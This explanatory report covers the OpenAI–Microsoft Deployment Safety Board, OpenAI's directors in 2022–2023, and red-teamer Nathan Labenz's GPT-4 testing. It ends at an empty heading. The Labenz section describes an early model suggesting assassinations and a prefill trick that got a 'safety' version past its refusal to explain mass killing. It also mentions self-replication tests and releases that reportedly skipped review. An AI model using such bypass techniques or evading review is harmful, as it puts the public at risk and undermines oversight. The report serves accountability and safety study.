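# The OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board and what OpenAI's directors knew about launches

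## OpenAI's directors, its partnership with Microsoft and the order of events

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft has been its main corporate partner since 2019. From 2021 the two companies ran a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. Former OpenAI employees and directors have said that in 2022 and 2023 some releases went ahead without the DSB's review, or without the knowledge of OpenAI's board of directors.

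The DSB, a review panel for models, is easy to confuse with the board of directors, which governed OpenAI as a whole and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, as it did in November 2023. The DSB could approve a release without the directors knowing about it, and managers could know of a release that neither body had heard about.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing that large models need, so in March 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which was 100 times the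 investment for first-round investors, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their own financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

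Directors of an ordinary company owe it and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. OpenAI's directors had no shareholders to answer to, as Confino (2023) explained in the week of Altman's dismissal, and the Charter declares that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". That wording goes further than the law, because the directors still had the ordinary duties of directors of a nonprofit corporation, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out. The firm suggested that the strong language about mission may have complicated their duty of loyalty. In practice, the structure gave a director who thought a release was unsafe good grounds for putting safety ahead of revenue.

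The directors needed information to use that power. Managers run a company from day to day, hiring people, scheduling launches and dealing with partners. Directors meet from time to time, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, vote on the largest transactions and otherwise rely on what managers tell them. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, the form that American nonprofits file each year, lists an average of three hours a week on the nonprofit's business for each outside director. For Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who were employees as well as directors, it lists five hours a week each on the nonprofit and 35 on related organisations.

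The outside directors also had almost no staff of their own. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026), a ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, sets out a largely undisputed history of both. After the for-profit company was created, the nonprofit moved all its employees there, along with substantially all of the intellectual property it had developed. The nonprofit reported two employees for 2022. An outside director who wanted to know how a model had behaved in testing had to ask people who worked for the chief executive.

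According to the same ruling, Altman shared a plan with Microsoft in February 2022 to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control. The nonprofit kept that control throughout the period of the disputed releases. When the directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI (2023) still described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

### The directors in November 2022 and November 2023

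OpenAI had nine directors when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and six when the board dismissed Altman a year later. Press accounts often wrongly list those six for both events.

OpenAI's 2022 tax return reports nine voting directors at the end of that year, six of them independent. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a digest of the nonprofit's filings, also lists nine directors for the whole year, so nobody left during it. Nobody appears to have joined either. The newest of the nine, Helen Toner, had joined in September 2021 (OpenAI, 2021), and *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* (Loeber, 2023), which is based on filings and archived web pages, shows no change in membership during 2022.

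| Director | Position | November 2022 | November 2023, before the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Employee: chief executive | Yes | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | Employee: co-founder and chairman of the board | Yes | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | Employee: chief scientist | Yes | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent: chief executive of Quora | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent: technology entrepreneur | Yes | Yes |
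| Helen Toner | Independent: Georgetown University policy researcher | Yes | Yes |
| Reid Hoffman | Independent: co-founder of LinkedIn | Yes | No, left early in 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Independent: adviser to Musk | Yes | No, left in March 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Independent: former congressman | Yes | No, left in July 2023 |

It is uncertain exactly when Hoffman left the board. Loeber dates his departure to January 2023, based on Hoffman's LinkedIn profile, but the news came out in March. Zilis was still on the board to vote for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, according to Local News Matters (2026).

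"Independent" here means only that a director was not an OpenAI employee. Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the company's first investors. Zilis had worked for Musk, who left the board in 2018 and later opposed OpenAI in court. According to the tax return, organisations related to the nonprofit paid Zilis and Hurd $75,000 each. Loeber saw a conflict of interest in D'Angelo's work on Poe, a chat service that partly relied on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. Loeber saw another in Toner and McCauley both sitting on the advisory board of the same AI governance organisation.

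Nobody replaced the three directors who left, so independents went from six of nine seats when ChatGPT came out to three of six a year later. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* (2023) also reported the three-of-six split. The statement announcing Altman's dismissal described a majority of the board as independent. That was true of the four directors who remained once Altman and Brockman were off the board, but not of the previous six.

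In November 2022 three of the nine directors, including the chief executive, were also senior figures in the company that launched ChatGPT. A statement that the board did not know about the launch must therefore mean that the outside directors did not know, or that managers did not inform the board as a body, since it is unlikely that no director knew. One or two outside directors also cannot establish from their own memory what the other four or five had heard.

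Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* that Altman returned on 29 November 2023 under a new initial board of three. OpenAI (2024) announced three more directors the following March, when Altman also regained his board seat. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company beneath it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also advance a stated mission. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors. Only two of the nine people who governed OpenAI when ChatGPT came out, Altman and D'Angelo, are on the Foundation's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

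### What Microsoft could do with OpenAI's models

According to the ruling in Musk's suit, Microsoft acquired its rights in stages. In July 2019 it agreed to invest $1 billion, build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and become OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing. In return it received a claim on profits and an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year. In March 2021 it invested another $2 billion, and the companies amended their agreement to widen Microsoft's rights to commercialise the technology that came out of the work. The $10 billion investment of January 2023 widened those rights again.

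So the 2021 agreement was in force in the autumn of 2022, when GPT-4 existed but the public had not seen it. Microsoft already had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology and owned the computers OpenAI used to build it. It also had a search engine, Bing, with a large audience.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether the partnership amounted to a merger. According to the CMA's summary in its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), both companies may commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property independently, subject to several restrictions. Those restrictions are blanked out at the companies' request, and the wording dates from 2025, so the decision does not establish exactly what Microsoft was free to do in 2022. But the launch of Bing Chat shows that Microsoft could release a product using an OpenAI model before OpenAI released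 that model under its own name. Microsoft opened Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, to a limited group of users in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March.

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they had no authority over anyone at Microsoft. Microsoft could not give them orders either, although it had invested billions in OpenAI. The two companies were connected by their contracts, the joint review through the DSB and what the CMA calls regular contact between senior decision-makers. If Microsoft gave users access to an OpenAI model, the directors would ordinarily learn of it from OpenAI's own managers, provided that those managers knew and thought it worth passing on.

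### How a test finding could reach the directors

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can find weaknesses before release. They might try to extract instructions for a weapon or get the model to abuse a user. Microsoft (2023), in a paper on its safety policies for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, describes testing both the model on its own and the product built on it, since some failures survive the product's safeguards. Its testers repeat their attempts because a prompt that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one the next time.

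Deployment means making a model available to people outside the developer, including in a limited test. A trial on a small share of a search engine's users is a deployment even if no company announces it.

A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers publish it when they release the model, so directors who first learn of a problem from the card learn of it too late to affect the decision to release.

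In outline, a finding about an OpenAI model could travel like this:

1. A red-teamer, on the staff or brought in from outside, gets the model to do something harmful and records the prompt, the answer and how reliably it happens.
2. A safety team tries to reproduce the result, judges how serious it is and proposes a remedy, such as more training, a filter or a limit on who may use the model.
3. Executives receive the team's summary and decide whether to release the model, delay it or restrict it.
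4. If the model is capable enough to require a joint review, staff of the two companies write up the risks and the safeguards for the DSB.
5. A manager reports to the directors, or a director asks.

Some of these steps are better documented than others. Microsoft's paper documents the joint review. The two companies had defined capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that triggered a review, and their teams prepared detailed records that could include the results of adversarial testing. The work of red-teamers, safety teams and executives is described here as developers commonly organise it, which does not prove that OpenAI followed each step for a particular model. Microsoft's description of the joint review does not mention OpenAI's directors, so any information they received had to come by another route.

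At each handover, someone also chooses what to pass on. A safety team may reasonably summarize fifty reports in a paragraph, and an executive may consider a problem solved once a filter is in place. A director would then hear that testing had taken place and gone well. A tester could avoid this by approaching a director personally, but the tester would have to know one, and the director would have to be able to tell a serious finding from an ordinary one.

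After the joint review, Microsoft checked the model again as part of a finished product. For hard cases it had a Responsible AI Council, chaired by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Microsoft's managers would handle any problem found at this stage, so it would be further removed from OpenAI's directors than one found in the joint review.

### Timeline

Much of the public evidence about the releases of 2022 and 2023 emerged well after them. Toner gave her first long interview about the directors' complaints in May 2024, which Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Other former insiders testified in Musk's suit, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The three-week trial in Oakland, California, ended on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*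 (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI begins to give outside red-teamers early access to GPT-4 |
| Autumn 2022 | A GPT-4 red-teamer takes test findings to an OpenAI director |
| Late 2022 | Microsoft tests GPT-4 on Bing users in India |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest a further $10 billion |
| February 2023 | Microsoft opens Bing Chat, running on GPT-4, to a limited group |
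| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 with a system card |
| July 2023 | Hurd resigns, which leaves six directors |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo |
| 17 November 2023 | The directors dismiss Altman |
| 29 November 2023 | OpenAI confirms Altman's return under a new board |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing models for severe risks |
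| 8 March 2024 | OpenAI announces the outcome of a law firm's review; Altman rejoins the board |
| May 2024 | Toner speaks publicly about the launch of ChatGPT |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's directors form a Safety and Security Committee |
| August 2024 | Musk files the suit that later goes to trial |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI announces its new corporate structure |
| 18 May 2026 | The trial of Musk's suit ends |

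## What the Deployment Safety Board was and how it reviewed models

Most of what is public about the DSB comes from two paragraphs, one by Microsoft and one by OpenAI. They appear in the companies' replies to the British government, which asked AI developers to describe their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Microsoft's reply, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), and OpenAI's, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), are both dated 26 October. Microsoft's paragraph mostly describes procedure, while OpenAI's is clearer about what the DSB could decide. Both companies were describing themselves to governments, and neither paragraph mentions a release that skipped the review.

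### What the DSB could decide

Microsoft dates the DSB's processes to 2021 and says the companies set them up before any law required it because they expected to need a thorough review before release. The companies probably had a commercial reason too, though neither gives one. Under the March 2021 agreement, either company could release something that damaged the other.

According to OpenAI, the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". On a plain reading, a launch that needed the DSB's approval could not properly go ahead without it. OpenAI's directors had no such power over launches. Because the rule covered "either party", OpenAI had a say in Microsoft's launches through the DSB, and Microsoft had a say in OpenAI's.

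The DSB's remit covered only deployment. OpenAI stated that the DSB did not deal with earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a given size. The company could therefore build a much more capable model and use it internally without asking the DSB.

The DSB's remit also excluded models below the threshold. OpenAI called GPT-4 the "first eligible deployment", which implies that ChatGPT, launched in November 2022 on a weaker model, did not need the DSB's approval. The DSB therefore had procedures for a year or more before any model was eligible for review.

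Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". The two statements are compatible if the other models came after GPT-4 and before October 2023, but neither company named those models. The companies may also have counted differently, for instance if Microsoft treated versions of GPT-4 as separate models.

### From the trigger to the decision

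A model that had reached one of the capability thresholds needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment", in Microsoft's words. A downstream deployment puts an existing model into a product, as Microsoft did when it built GPT-4 into Bing. The wording therefore covers a launch by either the developer or its partner, whichever comes first.

Someone had to judge that a model had reached a threshold before the review could start. Yet Microsoft listed "model capability discovery", or finding out what a model can do, as part of the review itself. The companies must have decided whether to review a model from an early estimate of its abilities, presumably made by the people who built it. If the estimate was too low, the model would have escaped review, and the DSB might never have heard of it. Such estimates are difficult because a better algorithm can make a model far more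 capable without making it much larger. OpenAI gave that as its reason for not calling its later Preparedness Framework a "scaling" policy.

Staff then wrote documents for the DSB that recorded how the teams had mapped, measured and managed the model's risks. Microsoft called these documents "artefacts". They drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (its internal rules for building AI systems) and on OpenAI's experience of releasing models.

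If a model can write convincing phishing emails, mapping the risk means discovering this ability and working out who might exploit it. A team might measure the risk by making a thousand requests for phishing emails and counting how many the model fulfils. It could then manage the risk by training the model to refuse, and repeat the requests to see how far the count has fallen.

Microsoft took this vocabulary from a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. Microsoft's account is therefore better evidence of what a DSB file contained in late 2023 than in the autumn of 2022, when outside testers were first trying GPT-4.

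The files included adversarial tests, and evaluations by outsiders "as appropriate", so an outside evaluation was apparently optional. No DSB file is public. But OpenAI described the outside testing of GPT-4 in its paper for the summit, and the results are the kind of evidence that the DSB would have needed:

- **Weapons.** Testers put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough on its own for someone to develop such a weapon, but that it made obscure public information easier to find and understand.
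- **Cyberattacks.** Security experts under contract found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code was short enough for the model to take in at once. It was poor at writing programs to exploit them. Given background on a target, it could draft realistic messages to deceive that person, and OpenAI afterwards trained it to refuse malicious requests of this sort.
- **Self-replication.** The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Early versions were ineffective at it.

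The last result shows why the DSB would have needed to know which version of a model a tester had used. The Center ran preliminary experiments on early versions, and developers keep training a model until shortly before release. A reassuring result might have come from a different version than the one awaiting approval.

The DSB then reviewed the file. OpenAI said the review strongly emphasized adversarial testing and explicitly considered alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Neither company explained whether the reviewers could question testers, order more tests or attach conditions to an approval, and the published description doesn't show how thorough the review was. OpenAI wrote that it had learned "valuable lessons" from the review of GPT-4 and would use them in designing the Preparedness Framework, but did not say what they were.

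### Microsoft's separate review of the product

The same model can behave quite differently in two products. A search engine adds instructions, filters and text from web pages, and its users ask different kinds of questions. After the joint review, Microsoft checked the finished product itself, which could catch problems caused by these differences.

Microsoft gave Bing Chat as its example. Its staff first red-teamed GPT-4 with OpenAI. A mixed group of experts then attacked the chat product over many rounds. Other testers used it as ordinary people would, since harmful answers can appear even when nobody is trying to provoke them. Microsoft also developed ways to measure harmful content, answers unsupported by the sources, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

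Microsoft's engineers added content filters, standing instructions to the model and links to the web pages behind an answer. They also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, because long conversations tended to drift. Microsoft did not date these safeguards, so the list does not show which were in place when the limited preview opened.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) says that in the last stage of a product review, senior experts examined a team's tests and safeguards and could impose further requirements before launch. Employees also had to report any use of AI that might cause serious injury, restrict human rights or affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life. A programme called Sensitive Uses received 300 of these cases in 2023, nearly 70 per cent of them concerning generative AI.

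The same report gives an example of a weakness that a review of the model alone would probably miss. Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own chatbots, which may give answers that their source documents do not support. The team raised the pass rate on relevant questions from 88.6 to 95.7 per cent by adjusting the product's standing instructions to the model. A model review would not normally cover those instructions.

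However, a product review gave OpenAI no vote and could happen without the DSB meeting. A Microsoft team that skipped the joint review could still test its product carefully and report truthfully that it had done so.

### Whether a small test needed approval

A test on 1 per cent of a search engine's users can still reach many people. In an invented example, Microsoft wants to try a new OpenAI model on 1 per cent of its search users in one country for two weeks. The model is above the threshold and the DSB has not reviewed it. If the search engine has five million daily users there, the test reaches 50,000 people a day. If each person asks three questions a day and one answer in 10,000 is seriously harmful, the test produces about 15 seriously harmful answers a day, or 210 over the two weeks.

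The published wording suggests that even a small public test needed a review. Microsoft promised one before a model's "first release", and a small release can be the first. The thresholds depended on what the model could do, and neither company mentioned an exemption for small audiences. Microsoft also called the restricted opening of Bing Chat a "limited release preview" and said its own testing came before it. Most importantly, the people receiving the answers are members of the public, who may not know they are part of a test.

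A manager who wanted to go ahead with a small test could reply that it is research, and that deployment comes later. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that releasing a product to a limited number of users, then widening access in phases, helps it find and manage risks that emerge during use. The manager could therefore argue that the DSB would make a better decision about the full launch if it had the test results. The manager might add that the search engine runs an early or modified version of the model that falls below the threshold, that Microsoft has reviewed the product itself, and that an engineer can switch the test off within minutes.

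The point about evidence is a good one, because some failures appear only when real people use a product. But it better supports running a small test after a review than instead of one. If every first test were exempt, the DSB would start reviewing a model after tens of thousands of people had used it. The argument about versions depends on the facts, and someone outside the team that wants to launch should check them.

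The companies may have agreed on an unpublished exemption for small tests, in which case the manager would be right. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, as a witness. She evidently thought that such tests did need review. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she cited a deployment of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the DSB had evaluated it.

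### What the companies have not published

Neither company named the DSB's members in its paragraph, or said how many there were or who chose them. Safety researchers would probably judge a launch differently from executives with products to ship, and a panel of either could be called a "Deployment Safety Board".

The voting rule is also unknown. If each company had the same number of votes and a majority decided, a disagreement between the companies would have ended in a tie, which should have blocked the launch because launches needed approval. But the companies could equally have agreed to let their chief executives settle ties, and then the DSB would not have made the final decision.

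The thresholds matter most because they determined which models the DSB saw. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed DSB review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review in Musk v. OpenAI Trial*. Her testimony suggests that the need for review was not obvious even to a senior executive who knew the models well.

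Companies can publish such thresholds, as Microsoft has since done for its own reviews in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) summarises an earlier version, which covers help with weapons of mass destruction, help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and the ability to do expert-level work without supervision. Microsoft may deploy a model that it rates as low or medium risk in these areas with appropriate safeguards, but a model rated high or critical needs further review and further safeguards first. Published thresholds let outsiders at least ask which rating a model received, whereas nobody outside the two companies could ask the equivalent question about GPT-4 and the DSB.

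Neither company described a penalty for releasing a model without approval. If their contract required approval, a company that released a model without it would have been in breach, and the other could have demanded a remedy. If approval was only a shared practice, the other company could have done little more than complain.

Neither OpenAI's paragraph nor Microsoft's describes a way for the DSB's decisions to reach OpenAI's directors. At Microsoft, a committee of the board of directors oversees responsible AI policies, and the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes regular progress reports to that committee. Microsoft does not say that individual DSB decisions went to the committee. OpenAI's directors may still have received reports that nobody has made public.

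### Whether the DSB still exists

In October 2023 OpenAI expected the DSB to continue. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework would "complement and extend" its existing safety work, including the DSB, but that the roles of both might change.

Later documents omit the DSB where a reader would expect to find it. The main text of Microsoft's 2024 transparency report never mentions it, though the report came out only seven months after Microsoft described the DSB to the British government. The report's passage on the OpenAI partnership lists three foundations for safe deployment: OpenAI's alignment research, its Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Its timeline of Microsoft's responsible AI work lists only the release of a software dashboard for 2021.

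OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, also leaves out the DSB. It names the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the directors' Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as the bodies that oversee releases. This omission is more striking because the update reports progress on commitments that include those of the British summit, for which OpenAI had written its account of the DSB.

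Other documents from 2025 are less conclusive. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, which covers a research tool in ChatGPT, mentions "governance reviews" before launch but does not identify the reviewers, so it is unclear whether the DSB was among them. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts the SAG in charge of the framework and of recommending safeguards. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, from the same month, describes testing before deployment by reference to that framework.

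Microsoft was also testing OpenAI's models separately. It says its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, carried out 67 operations in 2024. These covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft had less need of a joint review if its own specialists were testing the same models. But Microsoft's decisions applied only to its own products, so OpenAI could still release a model that Microsoft's testers disliked.

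The companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, and whether the DSB survived is not publicly known. They have since published separate policies. Microsoft issued its current *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026. OpenAI has published a document with the same title, which describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, September 2026) reported that Microsoft had reorganised its Responsible AI Standard to cover models, platform services and applications.

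The most likely explanation is that each company's own process has taken over the DSB's work, but the evidence is mostly a lack of public statements about the board, which could still be meeting without either company writing about it. If the DSB no longer operates, OpenAI has lost its formal safety vote on Microsoft's use of its models. An OpenAI employee who thought a Microsoft launch was unsafe would then have to rely on whatever the contract allows or persuade someone at Microsoft.

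## A GPT-4 red-teamer takes his findings to a director, autumn 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023. One tester, Nathan Labenz, was worried enough by what he saw to approach an OpenAI director, and learned that the director had never used the model. Labenz told almost nobody until November 2023, when, within a week of Altman's dismissal, he published the story in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and on his podcast.

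### Two months with an unfinished model

Labenz co-founded Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI, and first got access to GPT-4 as an OpenAI customer. In a feedback call, an OpenAI employee asked whether the model might be useful in knowledge work. Labenz answered that he already preferred it to seeing a doctor. The employee said that earlier models had failed to break through and that this one might fail too. Labenz asked whether OpenAI had a safety review he could join, and the company invited him onto the red team.

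Labenz dropped his other work and, by his count, tested the model for two months at 80 hours a week, unpaid. He thought the project was weak. About 30 people took part, half of them were engaged, and most had little skill at writing prompts. He gave more detail in a spoken version, which the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours replayed on its podcast. One tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, which Labenz put down to poor prompting. OpenAI's staff offered little guidance and told testers not to run benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models.

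OpenAI had trained the first version Labenz used with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. If the ratings reward only helpfulness, the model learns to help with anything. Labenz played an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, and after a few exchanges the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, naming some and giving reasons for each.

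Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version that it expected to refuse every unsafe category of request. In the essay, Labenz writes only that this version failed when he asked how to kill the most people possible. In his spoken account, which is more precise and slightly more favorable to OpenAI, the model refused the plain question but answered when he retyped it and added the first words of a willing reply, as if the model had already agreed. Other simple tricks worked within minutes. The safeguard therefore stopped few people other than those who asked once and gave up. When he reported this, staff told him they could not reproduce it and asked whether he was using the right version. Labenz was using the right version and had screenshots.

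Labenz nevertheless told OpenAI that he supported the release of GPT-4, and he did not ask the director to stop a launch. He thought that even without safeguards the model was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, and that its benefits would far outweigh its harms. He was concerned about the next model, because abilities seemed to be growing much faster than OpenAI's control over them.

### From the red team to a director

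Labenz asked the staff running the red team whether OpenAI had set conditions that GPT-4 had to meet before release. He also asked what the company would do if it could not control a later, more powerful model. They said they had a plan but could not discuss it. At least one condition probably existed, since GPT-4 needed the DSB's approval. The staff may not have known about the DSB, or may have considered it confidential.

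He replied that this put him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone else. They neither encouraged nor forbade it. He then consulted a few friends and contacts in AI safety, who had heard only rumours about GPT-4. They advised him to stay away from the press and go to a director, because several directors took the dangers of AI seriously. One of his contacts arranged an introduction.

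The meeting took place near the end of his two months, so around October 2022. Labenz had expected to compare notes, but he learned that the director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was good, and had not tried it. He remembers the director saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." He urged the director to use the model and to look into the gap between its abilities and OpenAI's control of them. The director thanked him and promised to do so.

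Soon afterwards the red-team staff called Labenz to a video meeting. They said they had heard that he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and that they were removing him from the project. Labenz later worked out that another red-teamer had told them. He believes this person feared that wider knowledge of such a powerful model would speed up a race to build more of them.

The director then wrote to him that she had spoken to the team, had learned that he was guilty of "indiscretions", and would take the matter up internally. Labenz heard no more about what she found. He considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided to wait. Weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a weaker model, with safeguards he found far better than those he had tested. He concluded that the company was more careful than he had feared.

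The essay refers to the director as "her". The three women on the board that autumn were McCauley, Toner and Zilis, all independent directors. In *Helen Toner* (2025), an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz told Toner that they had last spoken while he was on the red team and she was on the board. This suggests that the director was Toner, but neither of them said so.

### OpenAI's description of the same testing

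OpenAI's system card gives a larger number of testers, "more than 50 experts". Labenz's figure of about 30 can still be right, because he saw the group he belonged to between August and October, while OpenAI counted everyone over several rounds of testing up to the release. OpenAI thanks 41 testers by name in the card, including Labenz.

The timing also affects how engaged the other testers looked. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times and reported in *OpenAI's red team* that each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. Labenz's eight weeks at 80 hours a week come to 640 hours, 16 times the most that Murgia reported. A chemist who did 20 careful hours, most of them in December, would have looked idle to him in September. OpenAI also says that it chose testers for their knowledge of particular risks, so skill with prompts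 was not the main qualification. Labenz, who came in as a customer, was skilled with prompts but was not a specialist in those risks.

The two accounts agree on how the early model behaved. OpenAI describes a version called GPT-4-early, trained to follow instructions with minimal safety measures. One of the card's examples is a request for ways to kill the most people with one dollar, which is close to Labenz's test. OpenAI warns that it picked its examples to illustrate problems, so they show what the model could do but not how often it did it.

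They differ more over what happened to the findings. OpenAI says that it used red-teamers' prompts to train the model to refuse, and that the released version responded to requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5. Paul Röttger, whom OpenAI approached that autumn to test for harmful content, told Sifted that the company fixed the problems he reported and that he then tried again. Many of the testers Murgia interviewed called the assessment rigorous.

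Labenz had a different experience with one of his own reports. He had submitted a prompt that told the model to act as a criminal and trick someone into revealing personal information, and that even mentioned going to jail if caught. He says he ran it on every later version of GPT-4, emailed OpenAI each time it worked, and first saw a refusal with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. OpenAI's training may still have made GPT-4 refuse most such requests and missed this one, even though OpenAI already had his report of it.

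Another red-teamer, Aviv Ovadya, told Marketplace just after the release that such testing needed to go further. OpenAI wrote in the card that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of possible risks, and that people could still get around the released model's safeguards. The card does not describe any way that testers' findings reached the directors.

### How reliable the account is

Public documents confirm that Labenz was on the red team and that the early model behaved much as he says. He is the only source for the meeting with the director, her note and his removal. He has published none of the messages, and no second witness has come forward. He told his podcast audience that the conversation felt tattooed on his brain, but said he had recalled it so often that the memory might be somewhat corrupted.

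The timing of Labenz's essay is another reason for caution. He wrote it days after the directors had accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them, and he offers his story as a possible example. The accusation may have led him to remember the director as less informed than she was. He also did not hear what the staff told her about him. He writes that they called him untrustworthy, but he must have inferred this from her note.

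However, he does not write like someone with a grudge. He praises much of what OpenAI did in 2023 and doubts that his complaint led to Altman's dismissal. He also had something to lose by publishing, because OpenAI's website still listed Waymark as a customer and he admits he had kept quiet partly to protect that relationship. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, warned listeners that nearly everyone involved in the dismissal denied that it arose from a specific disagreement about safety. Those denials have little bearing on what a director knew a year earlier.

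Neither OpenAI nor the director appears to have responded publicly to the account. Toner did not respond to Labenz's remark in 2025, and had said earlier in the same conversation that she still owed OpenAI confidentiality about her time as a director. The only replies are those Labenz reported. He said that after his removal, staff told him he had seen an early moment in a longer process. When he complained about testers being kept uninformed, they said they had learned from the first round and would do some things differently. OpenAI later set up a standing network of outside testers so that it would rely less on recruiting them before each major launch.

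### What a director could learn from using the model

Labenz's subtitle says that "the board" had not tried GPT-4, but he had spoken to only one of its nine directors. At least one other independent director had used it a great deal. Reid Hoffman told Fortune (*Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’*, 2023) that he got access in July or August 2022 and decided to write a book with GPT-4 as his co-author. In a piece for Greylock, the investment firm where he is a partner, he dates his first joke from the model to July. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who ran the company, had presumably used it too. The directors' knowledge was therefore uneven, and Hoffman's case suggests that the director Labenz met was right to think she could have had access.

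In an hour with the early version, she could have asked for help with an obvious crime and watched the model provide it. She would then have known firsthand that OpenAI still had to build the safeguards, which she would not have learned from a demonstration.

But this kind of use provides only limited evidence. Hoffman asked for light-bulb jokes, which show how clever a model is but not how it responds to a criminal. A few prompts also cannot establish how often a safeguard fails. And she would have had to try again with the version OpenAI released in March.

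### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI had good reasons to keep GPT-4 secret. It feared that news of a powerful model would make other developers rush and neglect safety, and the forecasters it consulted predicted that a quieter launch would reduce this risk. Detailed findings can also help criminals, which is partly why Labenz kept his own prompt private for a year. He had also described an unreleased model to several people outside the company, and a developer cannot easily run outside tests if each tester decides whom to trust.

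These reasons are much weaker when a tester talks to a director, who already owes the company confidentiality. OpenAI could have protected its secrets and still given every tester a director to contact. Labenz had no such contact, and he spoke to outsiders partly to find one.

Labenz has since argued that governments should stop developers from cutting off red-teamers who report concerns. Toner told him in 2025 that whistleblower protections work best alongside a clear standard, such as a safety plan the company must follow, because "if you're worried" is too vague a test. In 2022 Labenz could not have shown that OpenAI was breaking its own conditions for release, because OpenAI would not tell him what those conditions were.

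### What managers did not send and what the director did not seek

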